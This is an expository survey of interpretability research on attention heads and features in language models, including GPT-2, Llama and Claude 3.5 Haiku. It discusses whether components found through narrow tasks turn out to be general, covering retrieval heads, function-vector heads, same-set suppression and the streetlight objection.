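Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and tested the model on questions that depend on that relation. In Pythia-12B, removing 56 heads for the next-year relation reduced accuracy on that task from 92% to 0%, but reduced accuracy on other tasks only from 83% to 79%. Removing 56 random heads left accuracy on the next-year task at 87%. The heads were less specialised in GPT-2 XL, where removing the next-year heads also reduced accuracy on another task from 71% to 45%. In the Llama-3.1 models, removing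 the heads for some relations had almost no effect.

In GPT-2 small, the method recovered all three name movers and both negative name movers. It also found 21 more heads that copy names. Wang and colleagues had identified only six of these, as backup heads. One of the others, head 8.11, belongs to the greater-than circuit, where it helps to pass on the start year. According to its weights, it copies 88% of the names tested. After "This is a document about", it copied only 23%, but in a prompt of repeated names, it copied 92%. Reading the OV table can reveal roles that no single task would show, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show when the head uses them.

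Each of the known name movers also implemented several other relations. Among heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 implemented relations from more than one of four broad categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). These figures are much lower than the 90% for GPT-2 small, but they cover only 20 relations, so they don't measure how many roles a head has in total.

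Choosing 20 relations is also similar to choosing 20 tasks, because a head whose role is not on the list goes unnoticed. Elhelo and Geva therefore added a search that needs no list. For each head, they selected the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthened most relative to their original length, and collected the five tokens the head promotes most for each of those. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe any pattern.

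GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. One head in Pythia-6.9B maps units of time to longer ones, such as weeks to months and months to years. This mapping resembles succession, but the successor head studies had not included such a sequence. A head in GPT-2 XL links terms from the same fictional world, such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber".

Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students could not see. If the sample is representative, the true share of heads with a visible pattern is just under half. Patterns were rarer in the early layers, perhaps because heads there prepare information for later layers instead of promoting particular next words. The method would also miss roles that pairs of single tokens cannot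 express, such as completing idioms or tracking positions.

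## 2025 to 2026: task-found components re-examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the components described so far come from GPT-2 and other small, openly available models. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic researchers looked for similar cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They again began with single tasks, then checked what the components they found did in other text.

### An addition table at work outside arithmetic

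In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They had trained a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the model's MLP layers using a large set of sparse features. This let them trace which features influenced which others on a given prompt. To see what each arithmetic feature responds to, they measured its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

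The model works on the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. The researchers call features like the 6-and-9 one "lookup table" features, because the model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, so its explanation would not have led them to this mechanism.

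They then looked at other text on which the 6-and-9 feature was active. Much of it contained no explicit sums:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. The observation had started at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the answer was 45.
- In a financial table, a cost rose by about $8,970 a month, and the feature was active where the next figure after $26,880 was due to start with 35.
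- In academic citations, it was active just before the year of publication. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A journal that publishes one volume a year and whose year before founding was 1959 reaches volume 36 in 1995.

For the *Polymer* citation, the researchers traced the whole computation. It used five features they knew from plain sums, along with one set of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals founded in years ending in 0. Suppressing the lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but it weakened the later sum features enough to change the result. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

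The result of an addition can also serve as an intermediate step. Given `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the model correctly outputs 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting "9", but they also feed into the multiplication. Other features that recognise the type of expression favour using the sum in the multiplication.

This is good evidence that one component has the same role in several very different contexts, and the *Polymer* experiment shows that the role matters in at least one of them. The researchers did not measure how much of the feature's activity in ordinary text involves addition. A single role is also less surprising in a feature than in a head, because transcoder training favours features that are active on few inputs. Nobody yet knows how the model detects that a citation requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

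### One adder for sums, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar kind of reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could find the answer by moving six steps around it.

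The researchers located the addition by searching for small subspaces of the residual stream that each carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If a subspace carries the starting month, copying its contents from one prompt into another should change the answer predictably. At the last token, this worked over 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, but the result of the addition could now be swapped. Weekdays, hours and plain sums showed much the same pattern, although the researchers had searched for the subspaces separately for each task.

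The researchers then copied results between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", with about its usual accuracy on month questions. Copying the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14 (or sometimes 114). The circle of months could not produce 14, because 2 and 14 are the same point on it. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the copied result gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month.

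Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, carry out most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. By the same measure, Feucht and colleagues found 16 neurons that matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28. Each neuron's response repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neurons with the same period together indicate where in that cycle the sum falls.

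The result fits earlier work on successor heads. Gould and colleagues found last-digit features shared by numbers and months, and Lan and colleagues suspected that an MLP layer converts positions into months. But the Llama study used only templated questions about adding forwards, so it does not show what the 28 neurons do in ordinary text. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

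### Why a head attends where it does

The March 2025 method had a large gap. It could show that information had moved from one word to another, but it did not explain why each head attended where it did. For a multiple-choice question, it showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how the model had identified B as the correct answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. If a sparse autoencoder's features have directions $d_m$, with activities $a_m$ at the current position and $b_n$ at the earlier one, the attention score is approximately

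$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\, \left(d_m^T W_{QK}\, d_n\right)$$

with further terms for constant offsets and for whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Each term belongs to one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position, so researchers can sort the terms by size and read the largest. The method explains the score for one pair of positions. It does not directly explain the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

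Kamath and colleagues applied this to a question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A fairly small group of heads carried the answer to the end of the prompt. A "correct answer" feature was active at 1945. The heads attended there partly because of a constant preference for correct answers, and partly because features at the current position indicated that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers tested this account by reducing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and the results supported it.

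The researchers also found heads that check whether a statement is correct. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model outputs yes, and a set of "concordance" heads attends from the colour back to "banana". If the colour in the prompt is red, a different set, the "discordance" heads, attends back to "banana" instead. Changing the colour features that these heads read was enough to turn a yes into a no. The same heads distinguished the correct statement 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers saw no clear evidence in either task that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given. They did not establish which other properties the heads can check.

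Kamath and colleagues warned that their names for heads describe what the heads do on the prompt under study, and they expected the heads to do other things elsewhere. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues examined one of the multiple-choice heads in ordinary text.

### From correct answers to relevant content

Their tool, HeadVis, collects a head's attention patterns from a large sample of text, groups the examples by how strongly the head attends, and can split any attention score into feature pairs with the method above. None of the examples that most strongly activated the "answer selection" head was a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues found this unsurprising because such questions are rare in the data and a whole head is unlikely to be dedicated to them.

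The attention patterns alone gave only a vague idea of what the head does, which is reportedly typical of heads in the middle layers. The feature pairs were more informative. In every example examined, the OV circuit copied content stored at the attended position. The QK circuit matched a feature that marks some content as relevant with a feature indicating that the model is about to produce content of that kind. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content is the correct option. The other examples included a function that classifies the sentiment of a text and a dialogue between two speakers. On this reading, the head helps the model repeat something from the context by identifying which item the model is about to mention.

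These examples use different features. The query feature for multiple-choice questions, for instance, is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one role, or many separate roles that happen to follow the same template. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in contexts well beyond multiple-choice questions. These features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the key matrix brings them close together. The researchers found the same pattern on the query side.

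The grouping therefore comes partly from the head's weights, which treat the different kinds of "relevant content" as similar, and not only from the researchers' wording.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single role, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and, more importantly, could not state the role precisely enough to test it. The description "content that the model has marked as relevant" does not specify what would count as a failure.

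### Line breaks, years and split words

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper examines how the model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings. The model isn't told how many characters each token contains, so it has to count characters, infer the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues chose this task because it occurs naturally in training text and models do it well. They suggest that such tasks may be promising places to look for general mechanisms.

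To study it, they removed the line breaks from a range of prose and put them back at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. It does this in several steps:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line contains. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which the head converts at about four characters per token and adjusts for long or short tokens.
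2. Other heads do a similar count from one line break to the next, which gives the line width.
3. "Boundary" heads compare the two numbers. The model stores each number as a point on a curve, and the QK circuit of a boundary head rotates one curve so that a character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the line is nearly full. Several such heads respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line.
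4. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the predicted word, and make a line break more likely if the word does not fit.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the counting heads on a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the characters `@@`, which mark the start of a section in files that list code changes, where it makes sense to start counting. From this, they predicted that `@@` would also disrupt the count in ordinary prose, and inserting it into one of their prompts did make the model less likely to break the line correctly. They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly code symbols such as `>>` and `||`, badly disrupted the prediction.

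Luger and colleagues further studied one of the line-width heads, the polysemantic head that links the two halves of a year, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks. Only the linking of line breaks had appeared in the line-breaking study.

The head might process tokens that look different to a person in the same way, in which case the three behaviours would really be one. To check, the researchers collected the head's query, key and output vectors at the pairs of positions where it wrote the most. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The researchers had labelled the examples using simple rules about the tokens, without reference to the PCA.

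The researchers use PCA to find hypotheses, not to test them. Vectors can differ along a direction that has no effect on the head's attention, and behaviours can overlap in the main directions but differ in others. The second problem applies to the answer selection head, whose vectors formed one continuous cloud. This is compatible with a single role but does not establish one. For the line-width head, the clusters and the attention patterns agree, and the three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at, though they gave no percentage. A stronger test would split the head into three smaller heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original.

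The simplest of the three roles is linking the two parts of a year. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit number, and the feature pairs suggested that the head links the two parts for all of them. When the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. This limit was not apparent from the attention patterns or the feature pairs, and neither explains it. The description "links the two halves of a year" is therefore correct for most of these years but does not reliably predict the head's behavior.

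### The foreign city in a list

The last head in the HeadVis study was not found through a task. Luger and colleagues began with the tokens it attended to and from most, which were mainly places, along with some people and sports teams. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from the Knicks, but not from the Nets, the team he is best known for. They then wrote their own sentences and saw the same kind of mismatch. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

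They tested this with 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. A head whose attention didn't depend on nationality would do so about 20% of the time. They call the behaviour same-set suppression. Unlike "copy suppression", this term describes where the head attends. The head attends less to items that belong to the same set as the current word.

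The head's weights produce the same pattern. The researchers computed query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities, subtracted the average from each, and measured the cosine similarity between them. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar, averaging 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero.

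The pattern is much harder to see in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. In one case, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Another head had attended from "a" back to the charity's name and written Zambian features at "a". The suppression head was responding to those features, which someone reading only the text could not have seen.

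Luger and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other names. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, Lusaka. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head avoids items from the same set, but attention was far lower for most of those countries than for Ivory Coast, so something else must have contributed. The researchers think they have found part of what this head does with places, but they cannot cleanly separate it from the rest.

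### A broader role, several roles, or the wrong unit

These cases suggest two possible outcomes when researchers re-examine a head they found through a task. The task may be one instance of a broader role, as multiple-choice questions seem to be for the answer selection head. Or the head may have several unrelated roles and the task revealed only one, as with the line-width head. In both cases, the first description was misleading about the head as a whole, though it was accurate for the task. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour in ordinary text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests", and add that the difference can be hard to describe.

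They base "rarely" on earlier studies and a few heads of their own, not on a measured rate. They describe the line-width head as about the cleanest example they found, so it is not typical. Kissane and colleagues' inspection of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small is still the closest thing to a count. Larger surveys should now be easier, since *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models. But someone still has to interpret the pages. Luger and colleagues also explain in the notes to their code that the analysis into feature pairs, which the answer selection head required, works only for models with a trained sparse autoencoder or something similar.

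Ordinary text can also mislead. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far heads depart from their predicted average behaviour. On natural text, induction heads scored in the bottom third, because the exact repetition they respond to is rare there. On repeated text, the scores of heads 5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 rose the most. A survey of ordinary text alone would have underrated these heads, just as a survey of the answer selection head's strongest examples would have missed multiple-choice questions. Task prompts can reveal such uses, even if they give the wrong impression of how common those uses are.

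More fundamentally, single heads may not be the right units to describe. Luger and colleagues would prefer to split an attention layer into units that each have one role, as transcoders do, imperfectly, for MLP layers. They expect this would split the line-width head into three units. They study heads instead because nobody yet knows what the better units look like. Existing methods let each unit write in only one direction, which suits some roles but not others. An induction head can copy any token and a successor head can increment many tokens, so these methods split each head's work into many units, even though it may be better understood as one operation. The answer selection head may have the same problem.

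One role may also be spread over several heads. Kamath and colleagues studied why the model continues "Aunt" with "Sally" in a text that has already mentioned Aunt Sally. They had to change the input to between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to stop it from predicting "Sally". They suspect self-repair, because they had to change fewer than half as many heads when they kept the attention of the others fixed.

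In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to the growing list of heads named after tasks, partly because one name can't describe a head with several roles. They split each head's QK and OV matrices into their main directions, known as singular vectors, and interpret each direction separately. One head can then have several descriptions, and researchers can compare heads by how similar their directions are. The method still starts from individual heads, so it helps less when several heads share a role.

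Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) drop that starting point in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a whole attention layer into simple pieces that can extend across heads. They look for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any input. Removing any combination of the rest should change the output little, even when the combination is chosen to change it as much as possible. They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

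In that model, head 1.1 looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but several others in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix, both active on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. The heads' OV circuits carry information from different parts of the residual stream, so the heads are not duplicates.

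This is strong evidence that one attention behaviour can extend across heads, though in a very small model. Luger and colleagues say there is still no example from a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to understand in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. This result is not quite that example, because attention to the previous token is easy to see in head 1.1 alone. A researcher who studied only that head would have described its behaviour correctly but missed that the same two pieces of the weights produce it in other heads.

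## How general components were first noticed, 2021 to 2026

Researchers found copy suppression, self-repair and the answer selection head by studying narrow tasks, but they did not find induction heads that way. Retrieval heads and function-vector heads, two other widely studied kinds of head, help show how typical these cases are.

### Retrieval heads

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model reads a long text with an unrelated sentence (the needle) inserted in it, then answers a question about that sentence. The needle might be a tip for visitors to San Francisco, such as eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that find the needle. Because induction heads copy text, the researchers thought a special group of heads might handle this kind of copying too.

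They say that a head copies a token if the head attends most to that token in the needle while the model is generating the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and counted heads above 0.1 as retrieval heads. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified in models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral).

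Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's test score below 50%, while masking random heads did much less damage. A model often gave part of the answer, such as the sandwich without the park, when only the strongest heads were masked, and made something up when more were masked.

Wu and colleagues then tried other tasks with one of the Mistral models. Masking retrieval heads lowered its score by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. Masking also hurt performance a lot when the model wrote out its reasoning step by step, which requires looking back at the question, but made little difference when the model answered the same kinds of question directly, presumably from memory.

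This is good evidence that the heads have the same role in several tasks and that many models have them. But the score depends on where a head attends, not on what it writes, and nobody has measured how much of what these heads do in ordinary text is retrieval. The score also counts only exact copying, so it may miss heads that find relevant text by its meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out.

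### Function-vector heads

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it continues with "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples show. Their method has four steps:

1. For each task, average every head's output at the end of prompts with correct examples.
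2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over all the tasks and keep the heads with the largest effect.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept ten. They call the sum of these heads' average outputs on a task the function vector for that task:

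$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Here $A$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is head $h$'s average output on task $t$. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model makes the model do the task without examples. On six tasks, including antonyms and English-to-French translation, GPT-J's average accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. On 34 further tasks, it reached 46.1%. The largest model tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, improved from 8.2% to 83.8% on the original six.

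The antonym vector also worked in sentences that don't resemble a list of examples. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it. All these figures cover only questions the model could already answer with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many tasks before choosing any. A head that mattered for only one task would have ranked low, so their method favoured general heads, unlike the method in the Mary-and-John study.

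Claims about induction heads also need revising in light of function-vector heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the top 2% of heads by each measure in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models no head was on both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the heads on one list usually also scored high on the other measure, so ablating induction heads removes some function-vector heads too.

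Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

Olsson and colleagues had linked induction heads to a different measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. On that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, although the gap shrank as models grew. The two results are therefore compatible, but induction heads are not the main reason larger models can learn a task from examples.

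Induction heads and function-vector heads may be related. Some heads behaved like induction heads early in training and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

### The tally

The table lists nine components for which researchers have some evidence of generality. The last column shows whether each is general across a model's inputs, across tasks or across models.

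| Component | What first drew attention to it | What established its generality | General across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | The weights of toy models with two layers | Repeated random tokens in many models, then examples in text | Models, and tasks to some extent |
| Copy suppression (head 10.7) | Mary-and-John sentences | The head's weights and ablations on web text | Inputs and tasks, with weaker versions in other models |
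| Self-repair | Ablating name movers on Mary-and-John sentences | Ablations on factual prompts and ordinary text | Tasks and models |
| Successor heads | Unclear, though number tasks had already singled out head 9.1 | A score computed from weights for eight sequences | Kinds of sequence, and models |
| Answer selection head | A multiple-choice question | Pairs of features in other text | Possibly inputs |
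| Addition lookup features | The sum 36 + 59 | Uses in tables and citations | Tasks |
| Retrieval heads | Needle-in-a-haystack tests | Questions about documents, written-out reasoning, four model families | Tasks and models |
| Function-vector heads | Prompts with examples, for many tasks | Other prompt formats, ordinary sentences, more models | Tasks and models |
| Long-prefix induction (head 5.1) | Features from a sparse autoencoder | Random tokens and training text | Inputs |

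Researchers first noticed five of the nine components by studying a single narrow task in each case, and function-vector heads by studying many tasks at once. They found induction heads and the long-prefix head with methods that did not start with a task. It is unclear how they first noticed successor heads.

This count favours tasks, because several of these cases are well known as examples of a task study that led to something broader. The starting points can also be ambiguous. Copy suppression has two, since Olsson and colleagues had noticed anti-induction heads in the same year as the Mary-and-John study. (They saw them on repeated sequences, which are just as narrow.)

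*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the literature, describes roughly 39 types of head and connects about half of them to a single task or test. Six types help with multiple-choice questions, and five belong to the Mary-and-John circuit. Others, such as heads that attend to rare words or join the pieces of a split word, have no obvious link to a single task.

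But few of the 39 types are known to be general. According to Zheng and colleagues, one weakness of the field is that researchers seldom check whether a head does the same thing in other tasks or model families. They slightly overstate the problem, since one of their two examples, the colour study, did compare its circuit with the Mary-and-John circuit.

The survey also shows that a name taken from one task can persist after a more general description is available. It describes negative name movers as heads that stop names from reaching the end of the prompt, and cites McDougall and colleagues for this, although their paper had already replaced that description with copy suppression.

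### Are tasks the main route, the cheapest or the only one?

Whether researchers first noticed most known components through tasks depends on what counts as known. Elhelo and Geva's search of the weights matched 250 heads in GPT-2 XL to at least one relation. If such a match counts, searches like this have found far more components than task studies have. If researchers must also show what a head mostly does in ordinary text, very few components from either source qualify. Task studies clearly lead only under an intermediate standard that requires a name, some causal evidence and at least one test outside the component's original setting.

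It is harder to say whether studying tasks yields more general components for the same effort, because nobody seems to have published the figures needed to compare the two approaches. For Kissane and colleagues' inspection of GPT-2 small, the team trained an autoencoder for each layer, and then one person read text for 1,440 features. This produced a rough description of many heads, but the published list of notable heads left out head 10.7. The Mary-and-John study found that head, but another team needed a second large project to work out what it does, so the effort of discovering copy suppression should include both projects.

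Researchers can find general components without studying a specific task. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by multiplying matrices. Luger and colleagues found same-set suppression by looking at which tokens a head attended to in ordinary text, although it is unclear how much of that head's behavior this describes. It is more plausible that researchers need artificial prompts at some stage. Elhage and colleagues used repeated random tokens, and Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences with a foreign city in each, but both groups used these prompts to test an idea they already had.

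### Why tasks expose unusual components

Strange behaviour is easy to see in a task with a right answer. Wang and colleagues noticed heads 10.7 and 11.10 because they lowered the score of the correct name. These heads would not have stood out in ordinary text, where late heads normally make many predictions worse. Self-repair was visible for a similar reason. The team expected the model to fail without its name movers, but it still mostly succeeded.

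Causal experiments are also easy to run on a single task, because researchers can change one name or shuffle the answers and know what should happen if a component carries that information. In *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*, Redwood described its ideal task as one where a simple text search could pick out every example in the training data and a short program could supply the answers. Researchers can also test their account of such a task on real text without labelling it by hand.

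Redwood's list of promising tasks included completing acronyms and incrementing citation numbers. Gould and colleagues later found that head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B helps with both of these seemingly unrelated tasks. A study of either task alone might well have led to this head, but it would not have shown that the head also helps with the other task.

Tasks can also supply definitions that researchers can use beyond the original task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to study a network. Researchers can take it apart and ask what each part does, or start with a role and look for parts that have it. Tasks are a good source of roles for the second approach. Once Gould and colleagues had written down what a successor head should do, they could search the weights of any model for one, without prompts.

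Other definitions remain tied to their original tests. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still identifies retrieval heads with needle-in-a-haystack tests, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) still uses Todd and colleagues' procedure to find function-vector heads. Researchers also partly choose how many heads to count as function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues used 10 in GPT-J and 100 in the largest Llama 2, roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. Finding such heads in a new model shows that some heads score highly on the original test, but not that they do the same job everywhere.

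### The streetlight objection

Researchers choose tasks that look easy to explain, so the mechanisms they find may be unusually simple. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discuss what happened at Redwood when Greenblatt instead picked a behaviour for its importance. Shlegeris co-wrote the Mary-and-John study, so the criticism also applies to his own work.

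Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. This choice accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss, and almost anything in the text can affect it. Greenblatt rewrote the models as a sum of terms, the simplest for the effects of single words on the prediction and the others for the effects of words in combination. Reading large amounts of web text then revealed many small rules that added to or corrected one another. Some depended on whether a word was capitalized. Greenblatt found no simple way to write them all down, and Redwood never published most of the work.

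Greenblatt thinks the streetlight problem arises twice, first when researchers choose easy behaviours and again when they divide the model in ways that highlight the parts they can explain. An experiment may correctly show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, even though many smaller mechanisms that nobody looked for produce most of it. To guard against this, researchers should report what fraction of the effect their mechanism explains.

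Few of the components in the table meet that standard. McDougall and colleagues reported that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's effect on web text, and Gould and colleagues attributed 38.2% of one successor head's benefit to succession. For retrieval and function-vector heads, the main figures measure how much performance on a task falls or rises, so they provide little information about what else the heads do.

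The best reply to the streetlight objection is that a component found on an easy task may also work elsewhere. Researchers found head 10.7 while studying a very easy task, and it turned out to have the same role across web pages on every kind of subject. This shows that an easy task can lead to a general component, but not that most of a model consists of such components. Kissane and colleagues found a wide mixture of features in 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which fits Greenblatt's picture at least as well.

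The "is" and "was" work is also limited as evidence because it used very small models. Greenblatt expects larger ones to be somewhat better in some ways but mostly no easier to understand. Most of the work is unpublished, so other researchers cannot check whether dividing the models differently would have given a simpler account.

### REMIX and the studies nobody counted

The table lists only successes, so it doesn't show how often studies of single tasks reveal general components. Estimating that would also require counting the studies that found none.

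Redwood Research ran a programme that could have provided such a count. The month-long research programme, called REMIX, was first held in the winter of 2022–23, soon after the Mary-and-John paper. Redwood wanted to test whether its methods would work when many people explained different behaviours in parallel. It also hoped to train and recruit researchers and to practise running large projects.

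The participants were to check their explanations with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood had developed that automatically turns a proposed explanation into a large set of tests. The method can refute an explanation but not confirm it. Redwood hoped causal scrubbing would make the work of many new researchers easier to review.

Little is publicly known about the results of Redwood's programme. Its page describes the plan but lists no findings. Some published work may have begun there, but outsiders cannot calculate a success rate without a list of the behaviours studied and the outcomes.

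*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous post from 2023, says that Redwood brought in 30 to 50 junior staff for REMIX. Citing private conversations, it says many of the projects failed because participants had too little guidance. If this hearsay is right, the failures are evidence about supervision more than about narrow tasks. The post also says that Redwood had never written up a significant fraction of its research, so many studies may be uncounted.

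Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe a broader disappointment from late 2022, when Redwood applied causal scrubbing to explanations that people had proposed over the years. The explanations scored much lower than the team had expected. Both now think Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all, because it could have spent the time on other things (Shlegeris mentions planning for AI safety). They were not judging whether studying tasks is a good way to find components. Shlegeris also says that if they were to do such work, they should have behaved more like biologists with the first microscope and simply reported what they saw, which is closer to a survey than to a search for one circuit.

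Another objection, which is correct, is that the original task never established that a component was general. For every component in the table that came from a task, later work on other prompts, ordinary text or the weights had to show this. Often that work also replaced the first description, as when "negative name mover" became copy suppression. The objection applies to surveys as well, because researchers still have to check a pattern found in ten features or in a table of weights on text that they did not use to find it. Tasks have provided a good supply of components worth checking, though the first descriptions of them were often too narrow.

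### Small models as a guide to large ones

As Gould and colleagues pointed out, studies of narrow tasks in small models are a good guide to large models only if the two share mechanisms. The evidence that they do is mixed. Induction, successor and retrieval heads recur in several model families. Copy suppression also recurs, but it is weaker and more spread out in Llama-2. GPT-2 Large has no head that passes the successor test.

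Retrieval heads persist especially well when developers modify a model. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further for long texts or for chat, and found that the retrieval scores of individual heads correlated at more than 0.8. Different model families also have retrieval heads, but in different locations, and the correlation between families was below 0.1. That low figure matters less than it appears to, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and head 15 in one model has no reason to match head 15 in another.

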